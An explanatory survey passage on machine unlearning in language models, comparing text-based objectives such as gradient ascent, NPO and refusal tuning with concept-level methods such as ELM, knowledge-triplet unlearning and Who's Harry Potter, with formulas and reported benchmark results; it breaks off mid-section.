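# Concept-level unlearning in language models: erasing knowledge rather than specific texts

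## How text-based unlearning works and where it falls short

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows or holds certain knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, that knowledge might be a private person's address, the plot of a copyrighted novel, or laboratory detail that would help somebody build a weapon. Most unlearning methods take a set of texts and lower the probability that the model produces them. A smaller group targets a concept, such as Harry Potter or golf, and changes how the model recognises, stores or represents it. Much of the case for targeting concepts rests on weaknesses in the text-based methods.

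### Next-token prediction, forget sets and retain sets

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to make the actual next token more probable. The quantity to minimise is the negative log-probability of the text, summed over its tokens:

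$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before position $t$. A model that has met Stephen King's birth year often enough will give "1947" a high probability after "Stephen King was born in".

An unlearning request usually comes with two collections of text, a forget set that specifies what the model should lose and a retain set that specifies what it should keep. The standard example is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote twenty questions and answers about each author, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on all of them. The task is to make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them from any other source. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for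 the field.

Training a new model on everything except the forget set would, in principle, be a perfect solution. TOFU does this at its small scale and uses the result as a yardstick. Retraining a full-sized model is prohibitively expensive, and *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) points out that every new deletion request would require another training run. Somebody would also have to find all the documents to leave out, which Maini and colleagues consider a major challenge in itself.

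### Lowering the probability of a text

Jang and colleagues proposed the simplest substitute, gradient ascent. It runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set $D_f$, so that the model becomes worse at predicting those texts. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, this amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

"Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models" treats knowledge as a sequence of tokens. Its targets were 200-token strings that an attacker could extract from the GPT-Neo models, and a string counted as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen. This standard is sensible for a leaked phone number, because the string and the secret are nearly the same thing. It is much weaker for a fact that people can state in many different ways.

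Suppose that after "Stephen King was born in" the model gives "1947" a probability of 0.90, "1948" 0.05 and "1946" 0.03. Applied directly to the scores, one small step of gradient ascent lowers the score of "1947" in proportion to one minus its probability, here 0.10. It raises every other score in proportion to that token's own probability, so "1948" gains more than "1946" and both gain more than an unrelated word. The downward push on "1947" grows as the token becomes less likely, reaching 0.99 when its probability has fallen to 0.01.

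The sum over tokens also doesn't single out the date. If the forget text is a biography, gradient ascent lowers the probability of "born" after "King was" and of "in" after "born", which are ordinary English phrasing. This can badly damage the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that under gradient ascent alone the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse.

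Gradient difference, one of the TOFU baselines, tries to hold the model in place by adding the ordinary training loss on the retain set $D_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{diff} = -\mathcal{L}(D_f) + \mathcal{L}(D_r)$$

The first term still lowers the probability of the forget tokens, while the second raises the probability of the tokens in the retain texts. This helps, but it protects only what the retain set covers. The combined objective can also overshoot, leaving the model worse at predicting the forget set than a model that never saw it. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) analyzes this in linear regression, with a weight ρ on the ascent term. Setting ρ to zero gives exactly the retrained model. Any positive ρ generally overshoots it, by an amount that depends on how distinctive the forget examples are and how far changes aimed at them carry over into the retained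 ones.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, deals with the runaway push. It compares the current model with the original, $p_{ref}$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The gradient turns out to be the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

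$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

At the start, both models give the response the same probability and the weight is 1, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent. With β = 1, the weight falls to 0.2 when the response is one-ninth as probable as it was at the start, and to about 0.02 when it is one-hundredth as probable. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent again. All tokens of a response share one weight, so NPO still lowers the probabilities of "1947" and "in" together, but more and more gently.

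On TOFU, when the task was to forget 10% of its fictional authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method Zhang and colleagues tested that passed the benchmark's test of forgetting while keeping most of the model's usefulness. That test checks whether the unlearned model rates true answers against false ones in the same way as a model that never saw the forget set. NPO did worse on KnowUnDo, a set of questions about private details. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that NPO with a retain term forgot 99% of what it was meant to forget but kept only 45% of what it was meant to keep. Its fluency score on the forget questions was close to 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues were introducing a rival method, and the gap between the two sets of results suggests that NPO's performance depends a good deal on the setup.

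### Where the probability goes

NPO changes how fast the probability of a text falls, but it still targets the text rather than the underlying knowledge. Because probabilities must sum to one, any probability the forget text loses must go to other outputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this as softmax only being able to displace probability. According to a general result in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), when training pushes one output's probability down, the output that was most probable among the rest is guaranteed to become more probable.

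A language model's second most probable answer is often its first in other words. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make a small Llama model forget a tenth of the TOFU authors, then asked it in which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes. The probability score for the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." Across its answers, a second language model rated NPO's output much closer in meaning to the original answers than a retrained model's output, and only slightly less close than the original model's own most probable rewordings.

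Li and colleagues responded by adding the model's own most confident answers to the forget targets. With the 1-billion-parameter model and a tenth of the authors to forget, this raised a combined score for forgetting and usefulness from NPO's 0.58 to 0.61, compared with 0.64 for retraining. Text-based objectives can therefore improve by covering more text, but the target is still a list of sequences, which now grows with the number of ways to express the same knowledge.

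Xu and colleagues noticed another sign of shallow forgetting. Storing the weights in bfloat16, a coarser number format, instead of float16 reduced NPO's forgetting score by 18.2% and gradient ascent's by 9.7%. Zhao and colleagues showed with a small network that classifies handwritten digits that different methods can reach the same loss on the forget set and still behave very differently on it.

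### Training the model to decline

The other common family leaves the forget text alone and teaches the model to refuse. In refusal tuning, researchers pair each question about the target with an answer such as "I don't know" and train on the pair in the normal way, together with the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{refuse} = \mathcal{L}(D_f^{idk}) + \mathcal{L}(D_r)$$

Here $D_f^{idk}$ contains the forget questions paired with refusals, for which TOFU supplies a hundred wordings. Training on it makes the tokens of a refusal more probable after "When was Stephen King born?", and "1947" becomes less probable only because the refusal takes up more of the probability.

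Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the contrast explicit. AI developers normally use it to train models on pairs of better and worse answers. For unlearning, the preferred answer $y_w$ is a refusal and the rejected answer $y_l$ is the one the model used to give:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

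The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely relative to the old answer than it was at the start. Removing the refusal term from this formula leaves NPO, up to a constant factor, which is how Zhang and colleagues derived it.

A refusal is at least fluent, but a model trained to refuse can learn to do so too broadly. Zhang and colleagues saw such models answer common-sense questions with "I don't know", and Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, saw refusals on topics unrelated to the target.

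All of these objectives date from 2024 or earlier, but they remain the standard baselines. Zhao and colleagues describe gradient-based unlearning as the dominant practical alternative to more computationally demanding approximations of retraining, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) still sets out the NPO loss in full.

### The answer "A"

Ye and colleagues use Stephen King's birth year to show a gap in text-based unlearning that rewording alone does not expose. Suppose a developer has applied gradient ascent to the sentence "Stephen King was born in 1947", and the model no longer completes "Stephen King was born in" with "1947". If a user then asks for the birth year in a multiple-choice question with the options A. 1947, B. 2004 and so on, the correct output is the single token "A".

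The loss contains one term for each token of the forget sentence, each conditioned on the words before it. None of these terms involves the multiple-choice prompt or has "A" as its target. The token "A" enters the calculation only as one of the thousands of alternatives to "1947", and the update, if anything, slightly raises its probability. The user has also typed "1947" into the question, so the model only has to recognise the year, and the unlearning did not train it against doing so.

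The update can still reach "A" indirectly, because the same weights serve every prompt. Write $c$ for the words before the date, $q$ for the multiple-choice question and η for the step size. To a first approximation, one step of gradient ascent changes the answer by

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(\text{A} \mid q) \approx -\eta\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{A} \mid q) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(1947 \mid c)$$

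The product on the right measures how far the two predictions depend on the same weights in the same direction. If both rely on one stored memory of the date, "A" should fall along with "1947". If the overlap is close to zero, "A" stays where it was. Li and colleagues analyse their own method with a similar decomposition, in which one factor is the direct effect of the loss and another transfers that effect to other outputs. The forget loss does not reward a large overlap, so whether the forgetting spreads depends on how the model happens to be structured internally.

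Adding the multiple-choice question to the forget set would not help much. Its answer, "A", has no connection with Stephen King and can become "C" when the options are reordered, so training against "A" teaches the model to avoid a letter. Refusal tuning also has a gap, because it trains the model to refuse open questions and no term in its loss covers lists of options. Ye and colleagues found that in Llama 3, all four methods (gradient ascent, NPO, refusal tuning and DPO) reduced the probability of the right answer less on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions about the same facts.

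### What is inside the model

Current language models are transformers, and three of their parts matter for what follows. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers that stands for the token when it enters the model. From then on the model keeps one running vector per position, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. The term $m_i^l$ comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the running vector by an output matrix to get a score for each token.

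The MLP has a helpful reading, due to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out a constant term, its output for an input vector $x$ is

$$m = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each key $k_i$ responds to some pattern in the input, and the strength of the response determines how much of the matching value vector $v_i$ the layer adds to the stream. The value vectors are fixed in the weights, so the layer's output is a weighted sum of them. Geva and colleagues took 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed human judges the texts that activated each one most. The judges found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows. Multiplying a value vector by the output matrix ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the vector promotes each token. One vector in the top layer ranks "line" first, and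 its key responds to the phrase "ship of the". In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues reported that single vectors often promote a concept that people can name. Recent research still uses this picture, including *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026).

A layer's prediction usually combines many value vectors, so we can't assume that each vector holds one fact. In the 2020 experiments, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 value vectors, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any one vector. The researchers also learned little about the lower layers from the ranking method.

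Gradient ascent could make "1947" improbable in two ways. It could weaken whatever retrieves the date once the model has processed the name, which would also hurt the multiple-choice answer. Or it could leave retrieval alone and block the token "1947" close to the output, in which case the model could still answer "A". Either change would lower the loss equally well. Xu and colleagues traced one question about a mailing address through an NPO-trained model and found that "address" still appeared in the layers below the twentieth, after which the model produced only the word "at". This looks like blocking near the output, though it is a single example.

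### Two kinds of probe, and collateral damage

Maini and colleagues asked early on whether unlearning carries over to different phrasings or questions, or only alters the output around one particular query. TOFU's own measure rewords the answer but not the question. Testing for this requires two kinds of probe. A paraphrase probe asks for the same fact with the same type of question in different words, such as "What is Stephen King's year of birth?" instead of "When was Stephen King born?" A format probe asks for the fact through a different task, such as multiple choice, filling in a blank, or spelling the answer one character at a time. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model with no knowledge of the subject should score 25% by guessing.

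Li and colleagues found that gradient ascent could leave a model repeating only the word "always". Such a model would pass any test of whether it had forgotten the target, so low scores on these tests mean little without a measure of collateral damage, the loss of knowledge, ability or fluency outside the target. In TOFU, this damage was greatest for the knowledge closest to the target. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5% of the invented authors, answers about the other invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors less so, and answers about general world facts hardly at all.

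Ye and colleagues argue for targeting concepts because the possible question formats are endless while the concept behind them stays the same, so a method that acts on the concept should not depend on the format. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish removing training samples from removing all of a model's knowledge of a subject such as bioweapons. But a broader target may also remove more related knowledge, and a method that erases Narnia along with Harry Potter has not solved the problem. It is still unsettled whether concept-level objectives make a model forget more than text-based ones do, when tested with paraphrases and different question formats, and whether they can do so without more collateral damage.

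## What it means to make a concept the target

In unlearning research, a concept is usually something a person could name in a deletion request, such as Harry Potter, golf, uranium or biological weapons. Researchers agree much less on how much knowledge the name covers. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) admit in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* that a concept is hard to define precisely, and they settle for a group of features, examples or words that people can understand, that share a property and that researchers can locate inside the model. This definition includes Sundays and guns as well as Harry Potter, but it doesn't determine whether a particular fact belongs to a particular concept. Three other definitions make that easier to decide.

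### Three definitions

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the broadest definition of the target, which is any knowledge about a concrete concept. After unlearning Harry Potter, a model should no longer be able to name his best friends or his creator, J.K. Rowling. This is probably close to what someone making a deletion request has in mind. But the definition doesn't specify what counts as "about" a concept, so in practice that depends on the test questions, ten per concept, which were written by GPT-4.

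Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, use a knowledge graph, a collection of facts in the form (subject, relation, object), such as ("Harry Potter", "defeated", "Voldemort"). Each entity is a node, each relation is an edge between two nodes, and a concept is one node with all its edges. Write $U$ for the set of triplets that have the target entity as subject or object, and $g$ for a function that extracts triplets from text. For every prompt $x$ and every triplet $u$ in $U$, the definition requires that

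$$u \notin g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; u \notin g(x + \mathrm{LLM}(x))$$

where the plus sign joins the prompt to the model's output. In words, the model may repeat a fact that the user has supplied, but it must not complete one that the user hasn't. If somebody asks "Who defeated Voldemort?" and the model replies "Harry Potter", the question and answer together contain the triplet, so the model has failed.

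As written, this condition already covers changes of format. If the question is multiple-choice, the answer "A" also completes the triplet, provided $g$ can match the letter to its option. The condition is also too strict, because it counts every lucky guess as a failure. Nobody can check every prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues test two cases. Node unlearning requires the model not to name the entity when the prompt describes it. Edge unlearning requires the model not to give an attribute, such as "Hogwarts", when the prompt names Harry Potter and asks where he studied.

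Gandikota and colleagues define the target as any text that the model itself would classify as showing knowledge of the concept, rather than as a list of facts. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), compares the model's predictions after a prompt that introduces an expert with its predictions after one that introduces a novice. A passage belongs to "bioweapons" to the extent that the expert prompt makes it more probable than the novice prompt does. The boundary of the concept therefore depends on the model and on the wording of the two prompts.

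### Where the definitions come apart

All three definitions keep Prince Harry apart from Harry Potter. They are different people and different nodes, and an expert on Harry Potter has no special knowledge of Prince Harry. In practice they are harder to separate, because both names use the token "Harry". Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, edited that token's embedding, along with some MLP weights, to erase Harry Potter from a small Gemma model. Afterwards the model could still describe Prince Harry but no longer recognised Harry Potter. This is only one example, but it suggests that a method can separate two concepts that share a word.

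Harry Potter is harder to define as a target than the prince. Hong and colleagues describe the target as a fictional character, while Gandikota and colleagues describe it as a literary universe. The fact that Ron Weasley's father works at the Ministry of Magic isn't in Harry's set of triplets, because Harry is neither its subject nor its object. But an expert on the books would certainly know it, so ELM's definition should include it. Hong and colleagues' definition could include or exclude it, although the MLP vector they use to illustrate the concept promotes "Ministry", "wand" and "magic" alongside the names. So two studies that report erasing Harry Potter may have tried to erase quite different amounts of knowledge.

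Some facts belong to two entities. The triplet about Voldemort's defeat is in both Harry's set and Voldemort's, so a developer who must delete one set and keep the other has contradictory instructions about it. The graph definition requires deleting it, since every edge of the target has to go. Hong and colleagues do much the same when they include Rowling in what the model should forget about Harry Potter. Some loss of neighbouring knowledge is therefore part of the request. A model that has fully forgotten Harry Potter can't say what Rowling is famous for, and a test of collateral damage shouldn't count that against it. ELM's definition doesn't make clear how to treat a biography of Rowling, and the outcome would probably depend on what the developer put in the retain set. Shared attributes are easier to deal with. Many people were born in 1947, and forgetting Stephen King should remove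 only the link between him and the year.

Knowing how to do something is hard to represent in a graph. Yamashita and colleagues give the example of making a bomb and leave such knowledge out of their definition, which covers only direct relations between an entity and its attributes. ELM's definition includes instructions because they are text like any other, and its main targets are hazardous biology and cybersecurity. But Gandikota and colleagues test forgetting mostly with multiple-choice questions, which measure whether a model recognises correct statements. That is not quite the same as whether it could guide somebody through a procedure. ELM's definition also takes in more knowledge that people would want to keep, because expertise in bioweapons overlaps with expertise in vaccines.

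### The other meaning of "concept erasure"

A separate line of research uses "concept erasure" in a different sense. The concept is an attribute that varies from one input to the next, such as gender or toxicity, and the aim is to remove it from the vectors a model uses to represent its inputs. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) starts with a set of these vectors, each labeled for the attribute. It trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the vector, then shifts every vector in a direction that weakens the prediction, and repeats. To preserve other information, it restricts each shift to directions in which the vectors of natural inputs vary. The method succeeds if a newly trained probe can't predict the attribute while other probes can still predict other attributes.

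None of this requires a model to forget a fact. If researchers remove gender from the vectors of a thousand biographies, a probe should no longer be able to tell the men from the women, but the edit changes only those vectors, not the model's weights. Conversely, a model could forget everything about Harry Potter while its vectors still showed that a text mentions the name. The terminology still overlaps. Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Suslik and colleagues both call their own work concept erasure, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses the term for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' edits to model weights.

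### What the texts are for

Concept-level methods still start from texts, with one partial exception. Besides ELM, these methods include EMBER (Suslik and colleagues), which edits token embeddings; Rank-One Concept Redirection, or ROCR (Ye and colleagues), which makes a model treat one concept as another; and PISCES (Gur-Arieh and colleagues), which removes features from MLP weights.

| Method | Texts about the concept | What the loss or edit targets |
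|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, NPO | The forget set | Those token sequences |
| ELM | 5,000 passages for biology, 1,000 for cybersecurity, 3,000 for Harry Potter | The difference between expert and novice predictions |
| EMBER | 300 sentences | Directions shared by the embeddings of the concept's tokens |
| ROCR | 5 sentences | The internal vector for the concept's name |
| PISCES | None for the edit itself | Features that promote the concept's tokens |

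The methods differ in how they use their texts. Gradient ascent targets the passages themselves, so changing the passages changes the target. ROCR uses its five sentences only to measure the activation that the concept's name produces, and five other sentences should give nearly the same result. It also needs 100,000 Wikipedia entries, processed once per model, to determine what the edit should leave alone. ELM is somewhere in between. Its loss runs through the passages token by token, but at each position it lowers the probability of any token that an expert would be more likely to write than a novice, whether or not that token appears in the passage.

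PISCES is the exception, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose features by looking at the tokens each feature promotes. But the features come from a network that other researchers trained on the model's activations, and Gur-Arieh's team still used questions about the concept to tune the edit.

### Letting the model write its own forget set

A method can also target a concept using a conventional training step. Yamashita and colleagues' method does this, so the choice of texts can be separated from the choice of objective.

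When somebody asks a company to delete everything about a person, the company often can't tell which training documents gave the model its knowledge of that person, and may no longer have them. *Concept Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Miura and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by having a language model write texts about the target and applying gradient ascent to those texts. A later version of the method, from 2025, adds triplets.

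Before training, the researchers repeatedly ask the original model to "Tell me about Harry Potter" and keep the answers as a fixed set of sentences, $X_{sent}$. Each round of training then has two steps. In the first, they ask the model in its current, partly unlearned state for facts about the target in triplet form. The original model checks these facts, and the researchers discard any it rejects. They turn each remaining triplet into a sentence and split it after the name, which gives $X_{ent}$ ("Harry Potter") and $X_{attr}$ ("defeated Voldemort"). Minimising the following loss makes the attribute less probable after the name:

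$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \log p_\theta(X_{attr} \mid X_{ent})$$

The second step lowers the probability of the fixed sentences as a whole:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \log p_\theta(X_{sent})$$

Both are ordinary gradient-ascent losses without a retain term, and the researchers also ran the method with NPO losses instead. Because the model produces new triplets in every round, the first loss keeps acting on whatever knowledge is left. For Jesus Christ, the model produced 37 triplets, and GPT-4 judged 35 of them correct. The early triplets covered central facts, such as his birthplace, and later ones gradually became more marginal.

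The main test covered 30 real people. For node accuracy, the researchers masked the person's name in the Wikipedia article about them and asked the model to fill it in. For edge accuracy, they masked an attribute in a sentence that named the person. They counted only items that the original model had answered correctly, so it scores 100% on both measures. The results for Mistral-7B, in percent, were:

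| Training texts and loss | Target (node / edge) | Other people (node / edge) | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article, gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.3 / 12.4 | 45.0 |
| Wikipedia article, NPO | 0.0 / 1.1 | 11.2 / 31.4 | 57.1 |
| Own sentences only, gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 | 17.0 / 33.1 | 51.0 |
| Own triplets only, gradient ascent | 80.1 / 23.9 | 83.5 / 95.9 | 61.3 |
| Own sentences and triplets, gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 | 69.8 / 84.0 | 59.1 |
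| Own sentences and triplets, NPO | 0.0 / 0.0 | 68.9 / 84.5 | 59.9 |

The original model scored 62.2% on the general benchmarks. The target's zeros don't mean much, because the researchers checked both scores every five epochs and reported the first check at which both had reached zero. The scores for other people are more informative. With gradient ascent, replacing the Wikipedia article with the model's own sentences raised edge accuracy for other people from 12.4% to 33.1%, and adding the triplets raised it to 84.0%. Then switching to NPO changed it by half a point. For Llama 3.1, the corresponding scores with gradient ascent were 20.6%, 54.8% and 70.3%, and NPO added 6.5 points.

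In this experiment, the forget texts mattered more than the choice between two sequence-likelihood objectives. The triplet loss also played a part, because it limits which tokens the update pushes down. Still, comparing a new concept-level objective with gradient ascent on a Wikipedia article changes both the objective and the texts, so a text-based method with better texts might achieve part of the improvement.

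Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to working with triplets at all because, to erase uranium by editing facts, a developer would have to list every relation in which the model knows it to appear. Having the model list them only partly solves this, since the generated triplets covered 38% of the relevant facts that Mistral knew and 43% of those that Llama knew. When the researchers supplied a list of relation types, coverage rose to nearly 90% and the models retained more of their knowledge about other people. Both versions reduced the score on the target to zero, so the models also lost facts that were not in any triplet, perhaps because the sentences mentioned them. GPT-4 judged about 31% of Mistral's triplets and 45% of Llama's to be wrong.

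Some evidence suggests that the method still acts on words more than on facts. In a separate test, one step of gradient ascent made proper nouns harder to predict, by more than twice as much as it did common nouns. Every question about the target asked the model to fill in a missing word, so we can't tell from the results whether the knowledge would reappear in a multiple-choice question.

### The case for concept-level objectives

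Ye and colleagues' argument for acting on the concept, once spelled out, has four premises:

1. People can ask for the same knowledge in an unlimited number of forms.
2. The concept stays the same across all of them.
3. The model handles the concept through the same internal machinery each time.
4. Developers can change that machinery without harming the rest of the model.

There are endless ways to ask about a fact, but the argument works only if covering a few of them is not enough. If a developer applied a text-based objective to open questions, fill-in-the-blank questions and spelled-out answers, and accuracy fell just as far on multiple-choice questions left out of training, the number of possible forms would no longer matter much. Ye and colleagues also assume a user who asks in plain language, with no access to the weights and no automated search for prompts, and such users may rely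 on fairly few forms.

It seems obvious that the concept stays the same for Stephen King's birth year, but less obvious for harder cases. If careful judges disagreed about whether a question concerned the concept, a method would have no single target to act on. Such disagreement seems most likely with procedural knowledge, since a question about growing bacteria might concern bioweapons in one conversation and food safety in another.

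The claim about shared machinery is easier to test. Ye and colleagues base it on research into how models recall facts. Attention gathers information about the subject at the last token of its name, and MLP layers then add the subject's attributes to the vector at that position. Any question that names Stephen King should pass through this step. Evidence against the premise would be an edit that blocks one kind of question and leaves another intact, and some results already point that way:

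- After training on triplets alone, Mistral could get from a person to an attribute only 23.9% of the time, but from a description to the person 80.1% of the time.
- Hong and colleagues found that prompts in a less widely used language activated a concept's vectors less than English prompts did, which suggests that other languages rely partly on other vectors.
- ROCR cut the probability of the right answer in Llama by 71% on open questions but by only 24.5% on multiple-choice questions. Guessing explains part of this gap, but ROCR covered less than half the distance to the 25% chance level.

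Concept-level unlearning assumes that a concept can be removed without harming the model's other knowledge. This assumption would fail if damage to other knowledge always rose in step with forgetting. Hong and colleagues saw this pattern in most of the methods they tested, though edits aimed at particular MLP layers did better. They also note that models often store concepts in overlapping directions, so editing one can disturb another. Gandikota and colleagues report some loss on closely related subjects after ELM. A fair test would measure damage to related subjects that have no direct link to the target. If the target is Harry Potter, for example, the test would use other fantasy novels rather than Rowling's biography. It would also compare methods at the same level of forgetting, because a method that forgets less will usually do less damage.

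## Using the model's own judgement of what belongs to a concept

A language model that knows the Harry Potter books can help identify the words that belong to them. Researchers can compare two sets of next-token predictions for the same text, one of which draws more heavily on the books. Words that are more probable in that set, such as "Hogwarts", probably belong to the concept, while the probability of ordinary words such as "the" should hardly change. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) used an early version of this comparison, with a second copy of the model. ELM later used prompts instead of a second copy, and builds its training target from this kind of comparison.

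### Who's Harry Potter

Gradient ascent damages ordinary phrasing, and after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" it would only make the model predict "Hermione" instead of "Ron". To avoid both problems, Eldan and Russinovich looked for what they call the generic prediction to replace each token, which is the token the model would have predicted if it had never trained on the Harry Potter books.

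To estimate it, they trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat further on the books, along with synthetic blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This reinforced model brings Harry Potter into unrelated text. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing before the phrase mentions the books. If $v$ stands for a model's scores for every token in the vocabulary, the generic scores are

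$$v_{generic} = v_{base} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{reinforced} - v_{base})$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula lowers a token's score only if that score rose during the extra training. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a score of 5 and "Tom" a score of 2, and the reinforced model gives them 6 and 1.5. The generic score for "Ron" is then 5 − 5 × 1 = 0, while "Tom" stays at 2, so "Tom" becomes the target.

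The formula doesn't always work. If the original model ranks "Ron" highest and the reinforced model ranks "Hermione" highest, the formula may lower "Hermione" and leave "Ron" on top. And when a passage already mentions Harry Potter, the original model often gives its top word such a high probability that the extra training hardly changes its scores, leaving almost nothing to subtract.

Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a dictionary. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and suggested a neutral replacement for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". The original model then processed the text with these replacements, and its predictions became the training targets for the unaltered text. Training on these targets teaches the model to continue "Harry Potter studies" as it would continue a sentence about somebody called Jon. The aim is to break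 the link between Harry Potter and magic. Renaming him would not do this, because a user could swap the names back.

The dictionary can make the trained model mix up names, because the target for "Harry" in "Hi, my name is Harry" becomes "Jon". The researchers reduced this problem by leaving repeated names out of the loss and lowering the probability of replacements for names that had already appeared. They then applied the formula above with the predictions on the translated text in place of $v_{base}$, took the highest-scoring token at each position as the label, and fine-tuned the original model for about 150 steps.

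Eldan and Russinovich evaluated the result with their own measure. They gave the model 300 prompts drawn from the Harry Potter books and had GPT-4 rate how much familiarity with the books the completions revealed. This familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell only from 57.7% to 55.7%. Without the dictionary, the method had no effect on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". The dictionary alone could match the familiarity score, but it reduced performance on general benchmarks somewhat more. Eldan and Russinovich warned that the books' many distinctive names may have made the task easier, and that non-fiction might be harder.

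Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* that the unlearned model retained much of its knowledge of Harry Potter. They pointed out that a model scores high on familiarity only if it produces terms specific to Harry Potter, which the training discourages. When they asked trivia questions instead, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short answers and nearly as well on questions with two options. It had also lost familiarity with related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

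Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, kept the name replacement and tried to fix its flaws. One of their examples is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau. Replacing his name with one other person's wrongly teaches the model that Wattenbach was born where that person was. Liu and colleagues instead substitute many people's names, one at a time, and average the predictions, so that no single false birthplace receives much probability. They also tell the model to use the replacement person's facts, and move any probability that falls on the replacement name back to "Wattenbach". They justify this using causal inference, since the model's knowledge of Wattenbach affects its next-word predictions, and averaging over the facts of many people estimates the predictions without that influence.

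### A prompt as a class label

ELM (Gandikota et al., NeurIPS 2025) gets both sets of predictions from a single unchanged model by putting different prompts before the text, so it needs neither the reinforced model nor the dictionary.

Let $X$ be a passage, $c_-$ a prompt such as "You are an expert in Harry Potter" and $c_+$ a prompt that introduces a novice. A language model normally takes the prompt as given and predicts the passage, $P(X \mid c)$. A classifier works in the other direction. It takes the passage as given and estimates how likely it is to belong to a class, $P(c \mid X)$. Bayes' rule links the two:

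$$P(c \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(X)}$$

Dividing the novice version of this equation by the expert version cancels $P(X)$:

$$\frac{P(c_+ \mid X)}{P(c_- \mid X)} = \frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)} \cdot \frac{P(c_+)}{P(c_-)}$$

The last fraction is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The model's ordinary predictions after the two prompts are enough to classify a passage, so there is no need to train a classifier. If a passage is four times as probable after the expert prompt as after the novice prompt, the model in effect classifies it as expert writing.

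Gandikota and colleagues then define the model they would like to have. It should make a passage less probable the more it resembles expert writing, and otherwise leave the original probabilities alone:

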